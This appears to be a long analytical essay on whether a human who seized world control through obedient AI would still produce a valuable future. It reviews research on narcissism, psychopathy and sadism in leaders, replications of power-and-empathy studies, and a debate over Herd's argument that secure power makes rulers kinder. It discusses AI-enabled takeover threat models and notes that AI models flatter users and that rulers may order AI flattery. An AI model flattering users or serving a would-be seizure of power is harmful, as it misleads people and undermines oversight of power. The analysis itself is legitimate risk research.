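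Narcissistic presidents were more persuasive and better in a crisis, according to historians, but they also behaved less ethically and were more likely to face impeachment. Watts and colleagues traced most of the benefits to extraversion and most of the harm to low agreeableness. The five highest scorers were Lyndon Johnson, Theodore Roosevelt, Andrew Jackson, Franklin Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy. Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act and Jackson drove Native American nations from their land, so we can't predict much from a high score alone about what a leader will do for other people. All five also had to deal with Congress, courts and voters.

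Psychopathy is rarer, though how rare depends on the definition. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopathic. *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on dark traits, reports that this estimate falls to 1.2 per cent on the main clinical checklist, which weights criminal behaviour heavily, and rises to 12.9 per cent among managers and certain other professionals.

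Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé reviewed 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely to become leaders (Iowa State University, 2018). This is less reassuring about world rulers than about ordinary managers, because even a weak tendency matters when selection is extreme. Suppose that psychopathy has a correlation of 0.1 with whatever it takes to reach the top, and that both follow bell curves. Of the one in a million people who get furthest, about 11 per cent would be psychopaths, compared with 4.5 per cent of people overall.

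Elections don't reliably screen these people out. Using expert ratings of 122 candidates, Nai (2019) found that those with higher psychopathy scores did better in elections. This may be partly because some psychopathic traits look like courage. Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues studied the bold, socially confident side of psychopathy in *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (2012), and Watts and colleagues report that it was associated only with better performance in office.

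Surveys in which politicians describe themselves give conflicting results. *What is malevolence?* cites a survey in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students on a five-point measure of dark traits. But Nai and Toros cite a Danish study in which politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. Politicians have reason to flatter themselves, so I would not put much weight on either result.

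The worst dictators are the most frightening evidence about who ends up ruling, and the hardest to interpret. Althaus and Baumann argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020) that Hitler, Stalin and Mao all had strong dark traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and had victims' loved ones watch. Hitler ordered a film of the hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann add that political chaos favours such people, because anyone reluctant to betray or murder a rival is at a disadvantage.

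Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that fanatical ideologies have probably mattered more than personality. But ideology does not explain everything, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev inherited Stalin's doctrine and did far less damage with it. Althaus and Baumann also name autocrats with milder temperaments, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew. Most of the milder autocrats they name inherited power or rose through an existing system, and someone who used AI to seize the world would have come to power differently.

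### What a narcissistic ruler would keep

The evidence is strong enough to expect a ruler to be fairly narcissistic, but not to expect a monster. A critic who says this defeats the argument for the floor, because a narcissist doesn't really share the core, goes too far. The central features of narcissism are self-importance, entitlement and a readiness to exploit people, and someone can have all three while enjoying good food, jokes, gardens and opera. *What is malevolence?* cites evidence that grandiose narcissists tend to have higher well-being than other people. If a future needs only one person who enjoys beautiful things to be valuable, that person could be a narcissist.

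Love and friendship are more vulnerable to narcissism. Narcissists tend to have less *affective empathy*, which means feeling something of what another person feels. They may long to be loved but care little whether the person who loves them is happy. So narcissism mostly narrows a ruler's *scope of concern*, meaning the people for whom the ruler wants love, pleasure or beauty, whether that is only themselves, their circle or everyone. An ordinary ruler would put family first and strangers far behind, while an extreme narcissist might value even family mainly as an audience.

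A narcissistic ruler would still need an audience, which is the best reason to think that narcissism would not leave the future without value. A misaligned AI that wanted tiny molecules would have no use for one. If the ruler wanted sincere admiration from people capable of judging, those people would need some education and some freedom to form opinions. Treating them well would be an easy way to earn their gratitude.

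The most hopeful case is a ruler with what psychologists call *communal narcissism*, who wants to be admired for being exceptionally caring. Such a ruler might want to be the greatest benefactor in history, and would therefore need people to benefit, preferably many people with lives worth being grateful for. The resulting future could be very good, even though the ruler acted out of vanity.

However, a ruler's desire for admiration protects people only as far as their welfare affects how much they admire him. Althaus and Baumann note that most dictators have spent enormous resources on personality cults, and many of their subjects were hungry and afraid while they applauded. We can't infer that the dictators found forced applause satisfying, since a cult also helps a regime spot dissenters, but they evidently didn't insist on contented admirers. A ruler with obedient AI could raise people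 from birth to adore him, so that their admiration was sincere however badly he treated them. He might not need many such people, and might not need any if AI admirers satisfied him just as well.

Narcissists' need for admiration also makes critics a threat to them. *What is malevolence?* imagines a narcissist who sincerely believes that he alone can save the world and has every right to crush anyone who disagrees. People can sincerely hold such beliefs. The cult leader Amy Carlson told her followers that she was "Mother God", but at least twice admitted that she was an ordinary human being, once while weeping in front of them. The review takes these lapses as evidence that she believed her story the rest of the time. A ruler who believed something similar would see disbelief as an insult as well as an obstacle.

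A narcissistic ruler's future would probably still contain pleasure, beauty and other people, but how well those people lived would depend on how they made the ruler look. I think this makes the future's minimum value much lower, but not negative, as long as the ruler has no wish to see anyone suffer.

### Indifference and cruelty

The core of psychopathy is callousness, a lack of guilt and of feeling for others, rather than the cruelty people often associate with the word. A purely callous ruler would remove people who were in his way, much as a misaligned AI might, and would not mind if they got hurt, but hurting them would not be his goal. He could still enjoy luxury and excitement, so his future might be slightly better than an empty one, but we could no longer count on love or friendship in it. It could also be worse than empty if something he wanted caused suffering as a side effect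 and he saw no reason to prevent it.

Psychopaths are often also impulsive, which lands many of them in prison rather than in power. Althaus and Baumann worry most about people who are callous but patient, because they can hide their callousness. Such people are rarely diagnosed, so estimates of how common psychopathy is may miss them.

Sadism is different because a sadist wants the suffering itself. A sadistic ruler could create victims and use advanced technology to keep them alive, and no one could stop him. If their misery outweighed whatever was good in the rest of his world, extinction would have been better. Obedient AI could supply convincing actors who felt nothing, but that would not help, because *What is malevolence?* cites experimental evidence that sadists care whether the other person is really suffering. None of the studies of elected leaders described here measured sadism,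 so we don't know whether it is more common among rulers than other people.

Milder forms of it are not extremely rare. The same review analyses answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, and nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. Some were surely joking, and many were probably thinking of a particular person who had wronged them. Most would presumably recoil from actual torture. But a ruler with obedient AI could act on a passing wish of this kind without doing anything unpleasant himself.

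Vengefulness may be the greater danger, because people with ordinary personalities can believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. In a German survey from 2021, about 12 per cent of people said they take revenge for a serious wrong. Habryka's reply that revenge ends when no enemies are left works for personal grudges, but less well for a ruler who counts a whole nation or religion as the enemy, or who thinks that children inherit guilt.

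One commenter on Davidson's post suggests that power-seeking people seldom have strong preferences about other galaxies, so the places a cruel ruler could see might be terrible while most of the universe was pretty good. This seems plausible for a sadist who wants to watch, although nobody knows whether sadistic rulers would also want suffering they could never observe. It is less plausible for a ruler who believes that justice requires punishment. Many people have believed in hell without expecting to see it, and a ruler who thought sinners deserved hell could want one built even in a place they would never see.

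## What holding power does to empathy and moral conduct

Even if a world kept cruel people from taking control, a ruler who cared about others at first might gradually stop caring. For more than fifty years, psychologists have tested whether power makes people care less about others. Some of their most famous results disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments, and most of the remaining evidence concerns how powerful people treat strangers.

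### How psychologists study power

The most common method is a writing exercise that takes a few minutes, which Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) introduced in *From Power to Action*. Some participants write about a time when they had power over somebody. Others write about a time when somebody had power over them, or about what they did the day before. Researchers assign the essays at random, so any difference in how the groups then behave should come from the essay. But a student who remembers captaining a school team has no power over anyone in the room. The student may also guess what the researchers expect and play along, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Sturm and Antonakis, in *Interpersonal Power*, argue that much of the experimental work on how power corrupts has this flaw.

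Other researchers give people an actual role. In 1972 David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise fictional workers in a simulated company, and gave half of the students powers such as raising pay or firing people. The students with these powers thought less of their workers' performance and wanted less contact with them than the other students did. A role like this gives people powers and someone to use them on, but it lasts about an hour, and the supervisor still answers to the experimenter.

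Researchers can also study people who already have high rank, or who say on a questionnaire that they usually get their way. Some of them have had power for decades. But corrupt people may be keener to get power, so finding corrupt officials doesn't show that holding office corrupts people. Sturm and Antonakis complain that much of the fieldwork fails to rule this out.

All three methods are very different from ruling a country. Participants couldn't have a critic killed, and they had to go back to ordinary life, where other people could refuse to cooperate with them. A weak effect in the laboratory therefore doesn't show that absolute power is harmless, and we can't estimate the effect on a dictator by scaling up the effect on a student.

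### Seeing things from someone else's side

In the best-known experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to write about either having power or lacking it, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. People can draw the letter to read correctly either from their own side or to someone facing them. A third of the students who wrote about having power drew it from their own side, compared with 12 per cent of those who wrote about lacking it. Journalists and management writers often cite this as proof that powerful people forget how things look to others.

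*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1* (Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk, 2017) repeated the experiment in person and ran online versions with American and British participants. Only the online Americans leaned in the expected direction. Overall, the odds ratio between the groups was 0.85, with a margin of error from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference. Galinsky's percentages give a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the groups are swapped, and either figure is far outside that range. Power might still have a small effect on how people draw the letter, in either direction, but it is probably much smaller than the original one.

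In a second experiment from the same 2006 paper, Galinsky and colleagues asked 42 students to imagine a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. In the scenario, the colleague then emailed the friend to say that the restaurant was "marvelous, just marvelous". The students knew this was sarcastic, but the friend had no way to know. Students who had written about having power were more likely to think the friend would see the sarcasm. On average, they scored the email 3.74 for how sincere it would seem to the friend, compared with 4.84 in the powerless group.

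Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, ran this test on 2,969 people, most of them students at 20 North American universities. The powerful group averaged 3.75 and the powerless group 3.80. The powerful group scored almost exactly as it had in the original study, but the powerless group scored a full point lower, so the original gap may have come from a few unusual students in the powerless group. The gap fell from 0.77 to 0.03 standard deviations, the unit psychologists usually use for such gaps, written *d* or *g*. A random member of the powerless group would score higher than a random member of the powerful group about 71 per cent of the time with the original gap, and about 51 per cent of the time with the new one.

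These failures cast doubt on the essay method as well as the particular claims. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues checked an earlier report that feeling powerful makes people much better at golf and darts (*Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, 2015). Among 603 people, they found a difference of only 0.09, indistinguishable from zero.

Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi (2014) tested whether power affects *motor resonance*, the tendency of some of the same brain circuits to become active when we watch an action as when we perform it. They had 45 people write about having power, lacking it, or the previous day. Everyone then watched a video of someone squeezing a rubber ball while the researchers used magnetic pulses to measure the brain's response. The response was weaker in people who had written about having power than in those who had written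 about lacking it. However, the group who wrote about the previous day did not differ significantly from either of the others, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*. So we can't tell whether power weakened the response or powerlessness strengthened it.

That matters a good deal for the floor. If people become unusually alert to others when they feel powerless, a ruler might be less watchful than a nervous employee but no less attentive than the rest of us on an ordinary day. Galang and Obhi (2019) found this pattern with a different brain measure, on which the powerless group differed from the powerful and neutral groups, and those two looked the same. We can't learn much about kindness from either experiment. Three groups of about 15 people are very small, and The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports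 calls for a larger repeat. Someone can also respond strongly to a hand squeezing a ball without caring whose hand it is.

### Responding to other people's suffering

*Power, distress, and compassion* (Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues, 2008) reports a more relevant experiment. Undergraduates completed a questionnaire about how powerful they generally felt, then talked face to face in pairs, each telling the other about something that had caused them great pain. Students with a stronger sense of power felt less distress and less compassion while they listened, and said they were less interested in making friends with their partner.

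Because the suffering was real, this study is better evidence than one that has people draw on their foreheads. But the researchers only measured the students' sense of power and did not create it. Perhaps being less easily upset by others makes people feel more powerful, rather than feeling powerful making them less easily upset.

*Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain* (Luo and Schnall, 2023) reports five studies in which powerful participants showed less empathy for people in pain, though the size of the effect depended on personality. Two of the studies randomly assigned people to play a powerful manager or a powerless subordinate, according to Luo's Cambridge thesis, *The Effect of Power on Empathy for Pain*. Random assignment avoids the problem with van Kleef's students, but a person playing a tough manager may act as they think tough managers act.

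FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, describes another test, a 2025 repeat of an older experiment on empathic concern. The researchers fixed the sample size in advance and found no significant difference between 136 people in a powerful condition and 129 in a powerless one. Together, these studies make it plausible that power somewhat reduces compassion for strangers, but they don't establish it.

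### Taking from others

A ruler's conduct matters more to their subjects than the ruler's feelings do. The most widely reported work on conduct is *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (2012), by Paul Piff and colleagues, which describes seven studies. In two of them, observers at road junctions in California found that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other drivers and to ignore a pedestrian waiting to cross. In the laboratory, upper-class participants took more sweets from a jar meant for children, and were more likely to lie in a negotiation and to cheat for a prize.

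The traffic results have not been replicated. *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung, Vosgerau and colleagues, 2023) repeated both road studies with large samples and a preregistered plan, and found no sign that higher-status drivers behaved worse. FORRT lists three attempts to replicate parts of Piff's work. Two failed and one had mixed results. In any case, an expensive car doesn't give its driver power over anyone at a junction, so findings about wealth would be relevant to rulers only if wealth changed people in the same way as power over others.

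In the experiment closest to a ruler's position, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*) made some participants leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. A leader could choose a division that was good for the whole group, or one that shrank the total but gave the leader more. Among 478 people, giving leaders more followers or more freedom in deciding made them more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense.

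A second study followed 240 people over repeated decisions. Leaders who had scored higher for honesty on a personality test behaved better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. The leaders who took the most had both a lot of power and high testosterone. Both studies come from one team, and a leader with more followers may simply have more to gain by exploiting them. The second weakness matters less here, because a ruler of the world would have more to gain than anyone in history. The leaders were also dealing with strangers, so we cannot tell from the result whether they would have cheated their friends.

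Losing power doesn't make people virtuous either. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* reports that people with less power lie more to make themselves look good.

Zhu, He and Sun (2024) estimated the average effect of power on helpful behaviour in *状态权力感对亲社会行为的影响* ("The influence of a temporary sense of power on prosocial behaviour"), a Chinese meta-analysis. They registered their method in advance and combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. All the experiments made some participants feel powerful and others powerless, then measured things like donating, sharing, volunteering or cooperating. A positive number in the table means that the powerful group helped more.

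| Situation | Results combined | Difference (*g*) |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | 106 | −0.08 |
| Other people could see the help | 10 | +0.75 |
| Nobody could see the help | 13 | −0.37 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 11 | +0.72 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 |

Power made no reliable difference on average. The average effect changed little whether researchers gave people roles or had them recall or imagine power, and whether the experiments took place in Eastern or Western cultures. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and much of the variation depended on whether anybody was watching. In one donation experiment, people who felt powerful gave more than the powerless when the organisers would publish donors' names, and less otherwise.

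Only the two large positive figures are clearly different from zero, and each is based on about ten results. The figure for unseen help just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the pattern is real, it fits the narcissistic ruler from the previous section fairly well.

### Does power corrupt people or reveal them?

Many psychologists now think that power mostly makes people act on motives they already had. Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh made an early case for this in 2001. They distinguished people with a *communal* orientation, who respond to what others need, from people with an *exchange* orientation, who keep track of favours and expect to be repaid. In one experiment, they seated students either in a professor's chair behind the desk or in the visitor's chair in front of it. Each student divided tasks between themselves and another participant who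 had not arrived yet. In the professor's chair, students with a communal orientation took on more of the work, while those with an exchange orientation left more of it to the other person.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found something similar for *moral identity*, which is how much being a good person matters to someone's self-image. They let 102 students take up to ten points each from a shared pool. Each point improved a student's own chance of winning a prize, but if the group took too many, nobody could win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took between 6.5 and 7 points. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5, while power made those with a strong one behave better, taking about 5.5.

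Contrary to Galinsky's result, Marianne Schmid Mast and colleagues (2009) found in experiments that people in a powerful position judged others' thoughts and feelings more accurately than people in a weak one, partly because they felt proud and respected. They were most accurate when the researchers asked them to imagine being a considerate leader rather than a selfish one.

Chen's and DeCelles's samples were small by the standards of *Many Labs 3*, and DeCelles used the same essay exercise that failed there, so their results need as much caution as the ones they contradict. But a much larger body of work points the same way. Tyler Sabey and colleagues combined 432 papers covering 269,534 people in *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025). The theory holds that having power makes people notice rewards and act freely, while lacking it makes them watch for threats and hold back. The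 evidence supported both claims, but it was stronger for the claim about having power. Changes in how people felt explained more of their behaviour than changes in how they thought.

In an interview for *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey says that power is associated with helping people and speaking up, but also with aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. He compares power to caffeine because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". The underlying review measured associations, so part of the pattern may come from bold people getting more power. But in 2003, Galinsky and colleagues found that people they had made to feel powerful were more likely to act in a social dilemma, whether the action helped or hurt the group.

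If power amplifies existing motives, it could leave the average ruler no worse while making the worst rulers much worse. Suppose we score how people treat others on a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and count anyone below −2 as dangerous, which is about 2 per cent of people. If power doubles everyone's score, the average is still 0, but about 16 per cent are now dangerous. Good rulers improve by just as much, but that doesn't make the worst rulers any less bad. The rulers we should expect probably score below 0 to begin with, so doubling their scores would make them worse.

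The honest leaders in Bendahan's study don't quite fit the idea that power only amplifies existing traits, because they should then have stayed honest or become more so. One explanation is that everyone has both selfish and kind motives, and a position that rewards selfishness brings out the selfish ones. A ruler's conduct would then depend on the temptations of the job as well as on character.

### Attention, restraint and need

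An official might let a village starve because he has not noticed the famine, because he knows about it but no longer feels obliged to send food, or because the villagers can neither help nor harm him. Psychologists tend to discuss these together as effects of power on empathy, but they have different causes, and obedient AI would affect each differently.

Not noticing other people is the easiest problem to fix. People pay close attention to those they depend on, and powerful people depend on fewer others. The failed replications and Schmid Mast's results suggest that powerful people can still understand others when they try. *A matter of focus* (Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people who received power felt more responsible if they had just been concentrating on another person instead of themselves. An obedient AI could tell a ruler exactly how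 every subject was living, which no emperor's officials could do, but only if the ruler wanted to know.

The evidence that power weakens restraint is stronger, since Sabey's review found across hundreds of studies that powerful people act more freely. A brain-imaging study by Pauwels and colleagues hints at how this might work. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that leaders who tended to put themselves first showed less activity in regions that help to control behaviour when they rated unequal payments that favoured them, but not when the inequality went against them. Those regions do many other things, so lower activity there doesn't show that the leaders were suppressing their consciences less.

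Weak restraint does harm only when a person has harmful impulses. In *Out of Control!?* (2015), people who felt powerful and had exhausted their self-control became less helpful mainly if morality was not very important to them. This matches Davidson's distinction between restraint and aims. A ruler who had lost all restraint might give away a fortune or have a comedian shot, depending on what the ruler felt like doing.

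Needing other people less is probably the most serious of the three, but experiments can barely test it because participants will need other people again as soon as they leave the room. Van Kleef's powerful students were less interested in befriending a stranger who was in pain, and the people in Zhu's meta-analysis seem to have helped more when it was good for their reputation. Both results make sense if ordinary kindness is partly a way to stay on good terms with people we may need later. Obedient AI would free a ruler from that need. Better information would not fix this, because a ruler can know precisely how people are suffering and still not need them.

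A ruler would still care about some people for their own sake, and these experiments give no reason to think that power would end such attachments. Nearly all the experiments tested how people treat strangers, such as another student, a follower in a game or the recipient of a donation. None found that powerful people love their children less or get bored with music. Sabey's review found that power goes with more happiness, pride and gratitude, so a ruler might enjoy life more than before.

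This evidence suggests that power would probably do little to undermine the part of the second claim that concerns a ruler's private life. The ruler's scope of concern is more likely to shrink, unless complete security softens people in a way that temporary power does not. Even a small change could matter a great deal when it affects billions of people. Suppose a ruler loves the same fifty people as much as ever but becomes 5 per cent less willing to spend resources on each of eight billion strangers. Together, the strangers would lose as much as if the ruler had cut off 400 million of them completely.

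## Whether secure power would make a ruler kinder

Psychologists can give people power for an hour or so, but they can't test how someone behaves when nobody will ever be able to take it away. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Seth Herd (2026) argues that permanent power would have the opposite effect to temporary power. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) He accepts that power and cruelty have gone together throughout history, but he blames the struggle to win and keep power. He thinks that once that struggle was over for good, most rulers would start to behave better and would eventually become better people.

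### Why past rulers were cruel

Herd thinks that most people wish others more good than harm, and that how they act depends heavily on their circumstances. Rulers have usually lived in terrible circumstances. Most monarchs knew that if they lost power, their enemies might torture and kill them and everyone they loved. They competed with rivals for land and money, and their advisers were too frightened or ambitious to tell them the truth.

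Herd attributes most of the suffering under dictatorships to these pressures, and reckons that famines caused by bad management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. In one of his examples, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Herd admits that his comparison depends on how we count deaths that a ruler did not want but was willing to accept. That is a large exception, because a ruler who knows that a plan will starve people and goes ahead anyway is not acting out of ignorance.

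Obedient AI would remove all of these pressures. Nobody could overthrow the ruler, he could have anything he liked without taking it from anyone, and the AI could tell him exactly what was going on. He could also make all his subjects richer than kings just by telling the AI to do it, so even a little goodwill would be enough. Over the following decades or centuries, he would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, ask the AI whether they had a point, and gradually learn from the answers. Herd says the ruler might make everyone celebrate a weekly day named after him for a while, but expects that most people would rather be a great hero than a great villain if both were equally easy.

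Herd gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance that one powerful person in lasting control of such an AI would bring about a good or very good future, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of a very bad one. He stresses that these are guesses, and he would prefer that nobody build such an AI until we understand it better. He claims that one ruler would be less dangerous than millions of people who could each use AI to invent new weapons, which could be true even if a single ruler would be very dangerous.

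Herd's figures don't allow enough for decent rulers who go wrong. He uses the same 1 to 10 per cent for the chance that a "truly horrible person" takes control, but he also lists ways a decent ruler could fail. They might never accept that some AIs can suffer, or might want something most people would hate, such as a universe of brutal competition. If 5 per cent of likely rulers are horrible and one in ten of the others makes a lasting mistake of this kind, the chance of a good future is about 86 per cent, below his range.

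### Russian serfdom and the price of kindness

Herd's main historical example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, when nobles lived off the forced labour of peasants. In his account, the nobles were selfish but rarely sadistic. Freeing their serfs would have ruined them, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble was close to bankruptcy and demanded more from the serfs to protect his own family. Herd concludes that the nobles gave their serfs' welfare a little weight and would have been generous if it had cost them little.

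He acknowledges that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, Fable and Sol, so his example is an illustration rather than evidence. His claim that sadism was rare is especially hard to check, because most serfs couldn't write down what was done to them. He also thinks the nobles could have lowered taxes and required less forced labour with relatively little loss of comfort, but mostly didn't, which is awkward for his account.

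This may not matter to Herd's argument. Suppose a noble values a benefit to a stranger at one thousandth of the same benefit to himself. He will give up one rouble only if strangers gain more than a thousand roubles' worth from it, which he can almost never arrange. But if an AI lets him provide a million roubles' worth of benefit for one rouble, he will do it. Herd is right that a very small amount of goodwill is enough when help costs almost nothing.

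But AI would make it easier to harm people too. A noble who disliked strangers just as mildly would also have left them alone if hurting them took much money or effort, and the same AI would let him hurt them with very little of either. The two nobles would have behaved alike in the nineteenth century but would behave in opposite ways as rulers of the world, so we can't tell from how people with limited power behave which kind of ruler they would be. One commenter on a related discussion makes a similar point about the hope that the powerful would spare 1 per cent of their wealth for everyone else, arguing that they may have some wish to be charitable but many also have some wish to lord it over people.

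Herd answers that most people feel more empathy than sadism, so the average should be good. A ruler may feel more empathy than sadism when summed over everyone, but that wouldn't help a nation or religion the ruler considered an enemy.

A commenter on Herd's essay calls its argument wishful thinking. The commenter says that nearly everyone is tempted to harm others at some point, and that bad people are those who give in even when they gain very little and the victim loses a great deal. Removing the temptation, the commenter argues, wouldn't make them good. Herd replies that an AI that can outproduce everyone would leave a ruler nothing to gain from robbing people.

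That is a good answer about money, but the critic also mentions rape. Herd thinks Russian nobles probably often exploited their serfs sexually, and that they did it mainly out of lust. An AI could not make a particular unwilling person willing except by tampering with their mind. Herd replied to a similar objection elsewhere that a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. But presumably many of the nobles would have preferred that too.

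### Rulers who do not need their subjects

Herd developed his essay alongside a debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, through some ten rounds, until neither wanted to change anything more. cousin_it thinks history shows that people have generally fared worse the less their rulers needed them or answered to them. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, although his motives were the same. The early United States had no use for the labour of Native Americans, and this did not protect them.

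Herd can fairly reply that these rulers wanted rubber or land, and that a ruler with obedient AI would have no such reason to attack anyone. The examples show that people are in danger when a ruler doesn't need them but wants what they have. They don't show what happens when he also wants nothing from them. Prisoners and people on welfare are closer to that position, and modern states mostly keep them alive. But taxpayers and voters in those states may need the same protection one day, and courts can enforce it, so we can't credit the kindness of rulers alone.

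cousin_it's example of famine in India is a more direct challenge. Millions of people died in repeated famines under British rule, and he points out that these ended with independence. Herd treats famine mainly as a failure of knowledge and competence. If cousin_it is right, governments also need a reason to act on what they know, and Indians gave their government one when they gained the power to remove it. Obedient AI would provide the knowledge and the competence but would take away the reason.

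A generous ruler might not be generous to existing humans. cousin_it imagines someone with so much territory that he can easily spare some for his favourite creatures, and asks why these should be existing humans "with all our imperfections". The ruler could design new ones or keep a few of us and discard the rest. Herd's argument that generosity would be easy doesn't address this, because an AI that makes it easy to look after people also makes it easy to replace them. If the ruler's new creatures lived happily, the future might still clear the floor, even if the people alive when he took over didn't benefit.

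A well-meaning ruler could also impose his beliefs on everyone. cousin_it gives the examples of conversion therapy for gay people and another attempt to create a New Soviet Man. Herd thinks controlling people's thoughts is obviously evil and expects basically good rulers to allow free speech, but many basically good people in history have disagreed with him.

### When real leaders feel safer

Some leaders are much more secure in office than others, so political scientists can check whether security makes them gentler. *Policy Disputes, Political Survival, and the Onset and Severity of State Repression* (Ritter, 2014) analysed events in all states from 1990 to 2004. More secure leaders were less likely to use repression at all, but when they did, it was more severe.

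*Conflict Processes and Courts* (Ritter 2010) argues that authorities repress people mainly to stop opposition and stay in office. Repression here means coercion that stops people from influencing politics, such as arrests, torture or bans on meetings, and its severity depends on how widely the authorities use it and how harsh it is. The paper also argues that open conflict is less likely to begin when a leader looks immovable, but that anyone who resists anyway tends to resist fiercely, even though they expect a fierce response.

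Herd could cite the lower frequency of repression under secure leaders, and cousin_it its greater severity. Neither finding supports them much. A secure leader's subjects may be quiet only because they have given up hope, and all the leaders studied could still lose office. A ruler nobody could remove would not need to repress people for the reason Ritter studied. If he repressed them anyway, it would be for another reason, such as anger or ideology, and the data can't show how common that would be.

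Temporary safety can also lead a dictator to purge his rivals. Sudduth, in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, found that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when those rivals are temporarily less able to stage a coup. Purging generals is more dangerous when they can fight back. Someone who had just gained control of the world through AI would be in a similar position. He would be safe enough to kill anyone who might threaten him later, but perhaps not yet confident that he would stay safe. He would run out of motives for purges only after he had killed every possible rival. Herd also expects that the early years could be bad, but regards them as a small part of a very long future.

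### Would the ruler want to improve?

Rulers have always liked advisers who agree with them, and cousin_it expects them to want an AI that does the same. He mentions the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic stop restricting how officials use its models. That demand concerned what the AI would do, not whether it told the truth. A ruler could want an AI that never refuses an order but always reports accurately.

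Herd admits that current AI models flatter their users a great deal. He thinks a superintelligence would rarely do so by accident, because it could not invent things or plan well without telling truth from fantasy. So a ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it, and would remember asking. Herd thinks the sort of person who seizes power would see asking for flattery as weakness. But in a note to the same essay, he predicts that rulers will order their AI to flatter them, because people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions. If that prediction is right, the centuries of honest criticism that his argument relies on might never happen.

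Comfort wouldn't necessarily encourage a ruler to reflect either. A commenter on the debate argues that people often improve morally because something has gone wrong in their lives, and that they usually try entertainment and shopping first. An AI could supply endless entertainment, so the ruler might never get as far as self-improvement. The commenter imagines giving the same power to a three-year-old who never faces a difficulty or matures unless he asks to. He probably wouldn't become a wise adult, and an adult with no need to grow might not do much better.

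Even a ruler who asked for help might not develop as Herd hopes, because his conclusions would depend on how the AI framed the choice. If it pointed out contradictions in his beliefs, he might try to make them consistent. The commenter notes that it could instead tell him, perhaps correctly, that he would be happier as a Confucian, a Christian or a Scientologist. The AI could influence him without lying, since it has to mention some options before others. Herd's hope therefore depends partly on the people who train the AI, and on whether careful thought tends to lead people to similar values.

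In reply, Herd retreated to a more modest claim. He said he did not expect anyone's values to change, and that a ruler needed only slightly more goodwill than ill will to do people good. This is easier to defend, but it drops his essay's most distinctive idea, that secure power would improve a ruler's character. Without that idea, the outcome depends on how the ruler feels about people at the start, and those most likely to seize power probably have worse feelings toward others than most people do.

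### The wish for real company

Tsvi BT, another writer on AI risk, gives a different reason a ruler might become kinder. He conjectures that over very long periods, people's kinder motives have more lasting effects than their cruel ones. Nearly everyone wants what he calls communing, which includes talking with others, understanding them and being understood, and working together on something nobody could do alone. A puppet can't satisfy this wish, because the other person has to be separate from us and our equal, with their own ideas and some authority over their own future. A ruler who wanted such company would have to leave at least some people free. They would influence him and have friends of their own, so his concern might slowly spread from one person to the next.

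He also argues that as we learn more about someone, our capacity to love them grows faster than our capacity to hate them. We can hate people we know almost nothing about, but it is hard to feel much compassion for them. The one exception he allows is that a cruel person who knows somebody very well can hurt them much more precisely.

One reader objected that spouses know each other better than almost anyone else does, yet many end up divorced and bitter. Tsvi BT answered that he was talking about the capacity for love rather than a guarantee of it, and about thousands or millions of years rather than the length of a marriage. Both points are consistent with his conjecture, but they also mean that no evidence from human lives so far can test it.

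His most persistent critic argues that a ruler would probably destroy the conditions for this process long before it could work. The ruler might alter his own mind, fix his values permanently, or kill everybody he had no use for. He might also write some careless rules for the rest of humanity, leave an AI to enforce them, and never think about those people again. None of this requires unusual cruelty. The critic thinks an ordinary person with such power would be impulsive and lazy, and would tell the AI to be quiet if it questioned his deepest beliefs. The critic admits that he would do the same to an AI that argued against his own ideal of human flourishing.

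Tsvi BT replies that if a ruler gave an order without understanding its permanent consequences, a properly designed AI would explain them and help him think before carrying it out. This would prevent some accidents, but a ruler who understood the consequences and didn't care could still go ahead.

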